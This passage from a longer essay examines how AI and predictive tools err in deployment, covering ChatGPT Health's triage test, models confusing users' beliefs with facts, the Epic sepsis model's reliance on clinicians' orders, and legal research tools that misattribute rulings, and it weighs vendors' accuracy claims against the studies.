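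This seems to happen because the models check the claim without being asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, answers about false claims were right 25% of the time when the reasoning checked the facts and 76% of the time when it did not. That is only a correlation, so Nguyen and Salim tested the effect of changing the instructions. With "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models confirmed 48% of false beliefs under the standard prompt, 81% when the prompt forbade fact-checking, and 37% when it required fact-checking.

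So the models were mostly able to do the task but were answering a different question. A clinic that uses a model to take notes could add one sentence to its prompt without waiting for the developer to retrain the model, but it would need to know about the problem first. It would also need to be careful about which tools it added the sentence to, because in a tool that gives patients advice, the same instruction could suppress corrections they need, as Nguyen and Salim point out. Nguyen and Salim also tested only single questions, so the effect may not last through a long conversation.

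### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began a test of how urgently it told people to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 60 descriptions of patients, covering 30 cases in two versions, one with measurements such as blood tests and one without. Three physicians decided how urgent each case was on a four-level scale:

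- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: book a routine appointment some time in the coming weeks
- C: get medical attention within 24 to 48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

The researchers submitted each description in 16 variations, for 960 responses in all. When D was the only acceptable answer, ChatGPT Health gave a less urgent one in 33 of 64 responses (52%).

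That figure, which made the headlines, covers only two conditions. Of the 33 responses that underrated the emergency, 28 concerned an asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood of people with diabetes. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it underrated the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate for real patients, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose to include.

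The pattern of errors is more informative than the error rate. The asthma patient has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, oxygen is low and carbon dioxide is raised, which the researchers take as a sign that the patient's breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassurance. It may have failed to distinguish a patient who can safely wait from one who looks stable but is getting worse, though two conditions are limited evidence for this.

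The 16 variations were minimal pairs in which the answer should not change. When two neighbouring levels were both acceptable, a remark that could influence the answer, such as one playing down the symptoms, raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3% to 13%. The patient's race and gender made no statistically significant difference.

The researchers also tested the banner with a crisis line number that ChatGPT Health shows to some users who mention suicide. For one patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms and history. When the researchers added laboratory values and vital signs, it appeared in none. The banner depended entirely on information that should not have mattered, but an average over the two versions would have suggested that it appeared at random half the time.

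OpenAI disputed the method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company had also said at launch that the product was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Patients use the product directly, so there was no hospital review committee to receive a warning and pass it on. The researchers published their warning in a journal and through the press. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advised people with symptoms such as worsening shortness of breath to seek medical care directly.

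The same release said ChatGPT Health had about 40 million users a day, which is probably far too high. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported that number before ChatGPT Health launched, and used it for anyone who asked ChatGPT about health.

### The same cases in other formats

OpenAI's objection can be tested. The original prompts required the model to answer with a single letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six early-2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the format. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. The table shows how many responses sent the patient to the emergency department in the four versions where the original study required it.

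| Case | Original prompt, letter answer | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, letter answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Share underrated | 17% | 50% | 21% |

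Two language models converted the free answers into letters. The middle column shows the first one's counts, and the 50% below it averages both.

The 50% does not by itself show that the models are less safe when people talk to them normally, because all the underrated free answers counted as C and many gave more urgent advice than a C indicates. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. A doctor on the phone might give much the same advice. The scoring rules counted only the main recommendation and ignored the conditions attached to it.

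The format can also shift the score in the opposite direction. In a separate experiment, the researchers used an asthma case that language models had written under a physician's direction. Each of the five models recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free answers. When they had to reply with a letter, three of the five chose emergency care between zero and six times out of 25. A tester who used only one format could have found a serious blind spot or none, depending on which one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that each format produces a new response, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring.

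The models did badly on the symptoms-only asthma case in every format. All six may share a weakness, or the physicians' answer may be too strict. The physician who checked the scoring for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think answer D was the only defensible one for someone who can still speak in full sentences. This is a problem for minimal-pair testing in general, because the method treats the expert's answer as correct, and here the experts disagree.

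I would not dismiss the original finding on those grounds, however, because of the asthma case *with* measurements. 

Given the same prompt, all six models chose D every time, while ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 13 of 16 variations. ChatGPT Health did worse than other models of its time on the patient with low oxygen, whatever the right answer is for the patient without measurements.

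### Whether the next release closes the gap

By the time a hospital reads about a distinction that a model cannot make, the developer may have replaced the model. If the new model can make that distinction, a warning about the old one wastes time and may discourage staff from using a tool that now works.

Two studies support this view. In the belief study, models released before GPT-4o were 15.5% less accurate on other people's false beliefs ("Mary believes that...") than on their true ones. For GPT-4o and later models, the gap was 1.6%. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models had to say where a person with a mistaken belief would look for an object. GPT-4o was erratic, and GPT-5 was almost always right.

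Models also seem to be getting better at recognizing medical urgency. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the company's free model from May, missed fewer warning signs than older models, and fewer than physicians who wrote their own replies. In July, OpenAI introduced a product that runs on newer models to replace the one Mount Sinai had tested, so the January results no longer describe what users get.

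But in the same belief study, the newer models did little better than the older ones when users stated their *own* beliefs. The older models were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and the newer models were 34.3% less likely. A hospital would have been wrong to assume that progress on one kind of belief would carry over to the other. Nguyen and Salim's results from August 2026 suggest that the problem persists in open-weight models, though they did not test the leading labs' closed models.

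It is also hard to tell whether a gap has closed, because researchers keep writing new cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* used its own respiratory questions and found that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of 50 high-risk responses, against 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, wrote 50 new cases for six systems, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Neither set can show whether a current model would now send Mount Sinai's asthma patient to hospital, because that would require running the original cases again in the same format.

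Deployers also don't always use the newest or strongest model. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, according to the Mount Sinai researchers' log. Its replacement gives free users GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Two people with the same symptoms may therefore get advice from different models.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested only cheaper models, on the grounds that triage products are most likely to use them. This is a reasonable guess based on cost and speed rather than a survey of what companies buy. Cheaper models can perform much worse than more expensive ones. On *PSEBench* (2026), a test of how well models sort reports of patient-safety incidents, GPT-5.5 scored 11 to 70 points higher than the small GPT-5-nano on all eight measures.

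There is less evidence that an update can open *new* gaps. None of these studies follows a product through an update and finds that it now misses a distinction it used to handle. The closest evidence is a comparison of two small models in Nguyen and Salim's data. Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, was better than the older Llama 3.1 8B at judging whether a claim was true (85% against 81%) but worse at confirming what the user believed (63% against 74%). The models come from different companies, so this is not strictly an update. But a deployer that switched from Llama to Qwen for better fact-checking would have got a model that was worse at taking notes.

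The objection is a good argument against undated warnings but a weak one against disclosure. When a warning names the model version and includes the test pairs, a deployer can rerun the pairs after each update and drop the warning if the model passes. Rerunning them takes little work once an expert has written them.

OpenAI's two announcements are not that specific. The June one reports that some kinds of failure, such as missing warning signs or not asking for context, have become rarer. The July one tells users that ChatGPT can still make mistakes and that they should verify important information. Neither text names a condition or a type of patient for which the models still do poorly. These are product announcements, and labs may disclose more elsewhere, such as in system cards, the longer technical documents they publish with new models. But general advice that ChatGPT makes mistakes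 is of very little use to someone with asthma, who would know when to ignore it if warned that it may underrate an attack while the patient can still talk.

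## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want an alarm that goes off before a doctor notices anything.

Epic Systems makes the health record software that 56% of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In 2018, Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model, which turns each patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in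 its information sheet.

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model, including the University of Michigan's. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* recounts that Karandeep Singh, a doctor who chaired the health system's committee on machine learning, became curious about how little vendors disclosed. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but nobody independent had checked. A hospital profiled in CAP Today set its emergency department threshold at 6 and expected about 30% of alerts to be correct. The alarm was already in use while the hospital collected data to test that expectation, and staff were responding to only 50% to 60% of alerts within half an hour.

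### Eight patients to find one

Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues (2021) ran the missing test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%).

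The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. The positive predictive value and the number of patients a nurse must check to find one true case follow from the same counts:

$$\frac{843}{6971} \approx 0.12 \qquad\qquad \frac{6971}{843} \approx 8$$

A nurse who picked patients at random would have to check about 15 to find one case, because one stay in 15 involved sepsis. The alarm reduced that to about eight, but it missed two-thirds of the cases. The figure of eight assumes that the nurse checks each patient only once. If staff checked again at every alert for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks per case, as Healthcare Innovation reports.

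Most of the patients that the model caught were already getting treatment. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Wong, Otles and colleagues took this number as a sign of how little the model added to ordinary care. Epic counted it in the model's favour, because doctors might otherwise have missed these patients. Both readings are fair. Finding 183 such patients in ten months is worth something, but the model flagged 38 patients for each one, and the benefit depends on staff still taking the alerts seriously after many that found no such patient.

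Jercich quotes the rest of Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the study's set-up hypothetical and said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. But a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught fewer than the 33% of cases it caught at 6, and its AUC would have been the same.

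Other hospitals have had results similar to Michigan's. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the model and got an AUC of 0.65. Two of the three come from Michigan and cover overlapping dates, so they are not really independent. The third covers nine other hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common.

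### Suspicion and disease

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figure comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs.

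Suppose two patients with the same fever and pulse are both developing sepsis. The first patient's doctor suspects it and orders antibiotics, which raises the score. The alert then counts as a correct prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Nobody suspects it in the second patient, so the score stays low, even though this is the patient the hospital wanted the alert for. Like the chest drain in the X-rays of collapsed lungs, an antibiotic order is a sign that treatment has already begun.

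In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on such clues. They used 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

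| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Patients to check per true case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 6 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 12 |
| Also before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 20 |

Before clinicians had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance, so changing the alert threshold would not have helped. Its positive predictive value at that stage was 5%, about the same as the share of all hospital stays with sepsis, so an alert gave clinicians no information about a patient's risk of sepsis.

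Some of the drop may have occurred because the record contains less data early in a stay and the patient may not yet be visibly ill. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by nine points, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 15, so perhaps more than half of Epic's drop reflects how hard sepsis is to predict that early. The rest suggests that Epic's model depended on what clinicians had done.

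The finding reached hospitals slightly misstated. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported the AUC of 0.62 as the model being correct 62% of the time before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* called the same number accuracy. A manager who read either could easily have concluded that the alarm caught 62% of septic patients by that point, when it caught 38%.

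Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published good results for patients. The evidence for such results is thin. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues write that they know of one study that found a possible improvement in outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alert than before. But an alert can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patient survives. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the alert.

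### What Epic's model briefs contained

Epic documents each of its models for customers in a "model brief", similar to the leaflet in a packet of medicine. Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, collected the briefs for 12 of Epic's most widely adopted models in March 2021, three months before the first Michigan study came out. The Stanford team combined 15 published guidelines on what such documents should report into a list of 220 items, and four reviewers checked each brief against it.

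The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, and the best reported 47%. All 12 briefs gave an AUC and explained how clinicians should use the model. Eight gave a positive predictive value, and five gave a sensitivity. Four described a test on outside data, and four broke down performance by subgroup. None gave a margin of error. The sepsis brief met 71% of the items in the guideline it followed best, 47% of those in the original proposal for model cards, and 15% of those in a checklist on whether a model is ready for live use.

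These rates are, if anything, too high, because the reviewers gave briefs the benefit of the doubt. They even counted advice to contact a support representative as a description of how to test the model locally. The reviewers agreed with one another on only 76% of judgements.

A completion rate is a poor guide to whether a hospital could have seen the problem of telling suspicion from disease. The AUCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 are all correct for the same model at the same hospital, and a brief that included any one of them would be counted as reporting an AUC. Two other items on the list are more useful for identifying the problem. Seven guidelines include an item on whether the people who determined the outcome were unaware of the model's inputs, but none of the nine briefs to which this applied reported it. Accurate reporting of this item for the sepsis model would have shown that a clinician's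 order could be both an input and the event that marked the onset. Seven guidelines also call for the weight of each input or something similar, which would let a hospital see how much an antibiotic order raises the score. One brief in 12 provided this information.

In 2021 Epic said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Customers may well have been able to get more than the briefs contained, but outsiders could not. Even Lu and colleagues did not publish the passages on which they based their scores, for copyright reasons. Epic's data scientists discussed an early version of the audit with the Stanford team, which led the company to add margins of error, its method for handling missing data and more detail on its algorithms. A hospital could not learn from these additions how a model performs before a doctor has acted.

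### The second version

In October 2022, STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* described a new version of the model, based on company documents. The changes address the Michigan criticisms fairly directly. Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use, adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, and reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders.

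Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on local data. The new version outperformed the old one, whose AUC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, at all four. The table shows the new version's results with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

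| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Threshold needed | Patients to check per true case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 8 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 4 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 5 |

The second column matters most because the AUC hardly falls when the researchers count only scores from before the first order. A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases.

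With the new version, Epic also advises hospitals not to rely on a score from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. This warning is more useful than an AUC because it describes a group that a nurse can recognise at the bedside.

However, the evaluation still depends partly on clinicians' suspicion. The study used a definition called Sepsis-3, under which a patient counts as having sepsis only if organ function worsens around the time that a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore does not count as a miss. Because the alarm was live, an alert could also prompt the orders that later made it count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found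 no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small.

A silent test avoids the second problem, since clinicians never see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, after training the model on local data. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before a blood culture or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. They conclude that the model's performance was not significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. The culture and antibiotic results support that conclusion better than the lactate result does.

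At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to check about nine patients to find each one. That is nearly the same workload per case as at Michigan in 2021, for a much larger share of the cases, though the two studies defined sepsis differently. The median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, but an alarm can come before the official onset time and still come after a good doctor would have acted. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians on a busy ward would probably be slower than people reading a prepared case description.

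Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reported the weakest results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They tested the version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, as most of these studies do. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

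Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the hours before onset and ignores false alarms earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis often go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The hour-by-hour figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, although it depends on the eight-hour window. Wong, Currey and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 with a 12-hour window and locally tuned models.

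The two groups also disagree about silencing repeat alerts for a patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise hospitals to do this because it reduces the total number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think an early false alarm often silences the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. A hospital that silences repeat alerts should therefore check which ones it loses.

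### Which hospitals changed what they did

All four health systems in the 2026 study replaced the first version with the second, Oregon and MetroHealth in 2023 and Emory and Michigan in 2024. All four first tuned the new model on their own patients, as Epic now recommended, and kept their procedures for responding to alerts unchanged. Michigan's own researchers had published the most damaging evidence against the first version in June 2021, yet that version was still triggering alerts there when the hospital switched in November 2024. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that they could not turn the alerts off to test both models silently because the hospitals depended on them for clinical care.

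Mass General Brigham tested the second version silently before considering whether to use it, to spare staff false alarms. Tufts Medicine was also running it silently when Tuttle and colleagues collected their data. Other hospitals gave up on the first version. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* describes hospitals that turned the alerts off because there were so many, and doctors elsewhere who learned to ignore them.

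Many customers stayed on the first version. Epic reported that in May 2025, two and a half years after the second version came out, 125 health care organisations were using the first and 78 the second. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. The effort of switching may be part of the reason. The first version worked with fixed settings, while Mass General Brigham had to match the new model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 encounters. A small hospital may not have enough staff or patients to do that.

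## Legal research tools that confuse rulings with arguments

A lawyer who doubts an AI tool's answer can open the case it cites. With the leading legal products, that case usually exists, but even a real case on the right subject may not support what the tool has written about it.

### What a citation has to establish

American courts decide cases largely by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer who states a rule of law has to cite something that established it. Much of a court's written opinion establishes no law, because the judge usually recounts the facts, summarises each side's arguments and describes a lower court's decision before giving a ruling. The part that later courts must follow is the *holding*, the court's answer to the legal question it had to decide.

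A holding binds only some courts. Trial courts in Ohio must follow the Ohio Supreme Court, but on a question of Ohio law they are free to disagree with Indiana's. A higher court, or the same court years later, may also overrule a holding, but the old opinion stays in the database with its original wording. Lawyers check whether a holding is still valid with a citator, a service that flags cases that later courts have overruled or criticised. The best-known citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and KeyCite, from Westlaw.

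In an invented example, a user asks a legal research tool whether an employer in their state can enforce a non-compete clause against a worker it has laid off. The right answer is no, because the state's supreme court ruled against an employer on exactly this point in 2021. The tool answers yes, and it could cite any of three cases in its database.

| Case cited | What the opinion contains | Distinction lost |
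| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021, the state's supreme court | "The employer argues that the clause binds every former worker", then a ruling against the employer | Argument and ruling |
| 2018, a neighbouring state's supreme court | A ruling that employers can enforce such clauses | Binding and non-binding court |
| 2009, the state's own appeals court | The same ruling, which the 2021 case overruled | Law in force and law since overruled |

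All three cases would pass a check that they exist. A citator would flag the 2009 case, and a lawyer who looks at the name of the court would see the problem with the 2018 case. The 2021 case is good law from the right court, so it passes every quick check. Only someone who reads the passage will notice that it reports the employer's argument. A tool that makes this mistake fails to track who asserted something, rather like the models that could not separate a user's belief from the facts.

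*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should count all such answers as failures, since a dissent, an agency's FAQ page and a controlling statute cannot support the same claims. An answer can also cite a real and relevant source for too broad a claim. For example, the federal rule that gives a party 30 days to appeal does not support a general 30-day limit, because some appeals have other deadlines.

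### Testing the products on 202 questions

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first systematic test of the leading commercial legal research tools. They tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. For comparison, the researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database.

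Of the 202 queries, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions that appeals courts have answered differently. A further 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached solar panels. The researchers registered the queries publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. They graded the answers by hand, and a colleague who regraded 48 of them without seeing the first grades agreed on 85%.

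The study counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support its claims, even if every cited case is real. "The Constitution protects same-sex marriage" is correct, but an answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, as its source would be a hallucination. The study counts refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

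| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), so the databases did help. Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the table only because it so seldom gave a full answer. Of the complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's and nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's were hallucinated.

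Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw did worse than Lexis+ AI partly because its answers were longer, and a single false statement was enough to fail an answer. A rough calculation supports them up to a point. If errors were spread evenly over the words, Lexis+ AI answers of Westlaw's length would have had a hallucination rate of

$$1-(1-0.17)^{350/219} \approx 0.26$$

That is about halfway from 17% to 33%, so length could explain roughly half of the gap.

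### Real cases with the wrong ruling

Magesh and colleagues print ten of Westlaw's hallucinations, and every case named in them exists. One answer cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. Seven of the ten attached the wrong ruling to a case or credited a ruling to the wrong court. Two of those seven presented a trial court's decision as the law when the cited opinion had reversed it.

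Another two answers attributed to the court something a party had said. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game Second Life, the defendant, Linden, had announced, according to the opinion, that it would recognise players' intellectual property in what they created. Westlaw's answer attributed this recognition to the court. In the other case, a defendant argued that a federal statute was unconstitutional, and the appeals court rejected the argument. Westlaw's answer was that the court had recognised the statute as unconstitutional. A lawyer who relied on that answer would have cited a real case to a judge for the opposite of what it held.

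Lexis+ AI had more trouble with law that was no longer in force. It described a California rule on searching cars as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it. It also described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the state supreme court decision that struck it down. Ask Practical Law AI applied an abortion standard that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and one of the articles it cited had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

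The paper does not count how often each distinction failed. It does sort the hallucinations by likely cause, which the researchers inferred by comparing each answer with the documents that the product had retrieved. They give each cause as a share of a product's hallucinations. Multiplying by the hallucination rate turns that into a share of all queries:

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
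| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 8% | 7% | 6% |
| Source did not apply (wrong place, wrong court, overruled) | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Model misread or misreasoned from the text | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 1% | 0% | 1% |

A hallucination can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to the hallucination rates. The first two rows are nearly the same for all three products, and almost all of the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is in the third. Westlaw seems to have found suitable cases about as often as Lexis+ AI but misdescribed them four times as often. The *Bragg* error belongs in the third row. A firm that knew this, and not just the overall rates of 33% and 17%, would tell its Westlaw users to compare the answer with the text of the case, and its Lexis+ AI users to also check whether the tool had found the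 right case.

Two examples show that a party's argument can be mistaken for a court's ruling, but not that Westlaw was generally unable to tell them apart. Testing for that would require pairs of passages that are identical except for the attribution, such as "The defendant contends that" in one and "We hold that" in the other. The study had no such pairs, and it ran each query only once on each product, so some of the errors may have been random.

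### What the vendors had promised

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had promised that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The full quotation in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) shows that he meant made-up cases and statutes. Read that way, the claims are compatible with most of the errors above, because those errors involved real cases. A buyer who thought "hallucination-free" meant that the citations supported the answers would have been badly misled.

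The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practice guides rather than cases. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, a company executive, Emily Colbert, objected that the product was not built for case law research and was designed to decline many such questions. That was a fair complaint about the comparison with Lexis+ AI. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked the Westlaw tool one of the failed questions, and it answered correctly. But Daniel Ho, a co-author, told LawSites that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Colbert wrote that the company provided access after seeing the paper shortly before publication, while the researchers say they got access after the release.

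They then ran all the queries on the Westlaw tool. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but also hallucinated about twice as often. Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer, had found about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". He thought the study had included types of question that customers rarely ask.

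Both figures could be accurate for different sets of questions. Magesh and colleagues say they made their queries hard on purpose and were not estimating an everyday error rate. But hallucinations were also common on general research questions, the ordinary use of such a tool, which counts against Dahn's explanation. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or its definition of accuracy, so a law firm could settle the matter only by testing the product itself.

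LexisNexis disputed how the study counted hallucinations. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that the researchers had taken "a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. He explained that "linked" means the user can open the source. Magesh and colleagues answer that, by that definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling on school segregation, in reply to every query and still count as hallucination-free. Their argument is stronger, because a lawyer needs a citation that supports the point. Despite its objections, LexisNexis used the first version of the study in its marketing, presenting it as a win over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

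Dahn also conceded that these products "could be more explicit about specific limitations", which matters more to deployers than the dispute over percentages. Since the Westlaw tool's launch, its homepage had carried a notice that the tool "can occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should use it alongside other research. Firms could learn from the notice that errors occurred, but not that the tool might attribute a party's argument to a court. Magesh and colleagues warned that vague or inflated claims could expose the vendors to lawsuits and regulatory action.

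### Newer tools and automatic citation checkers

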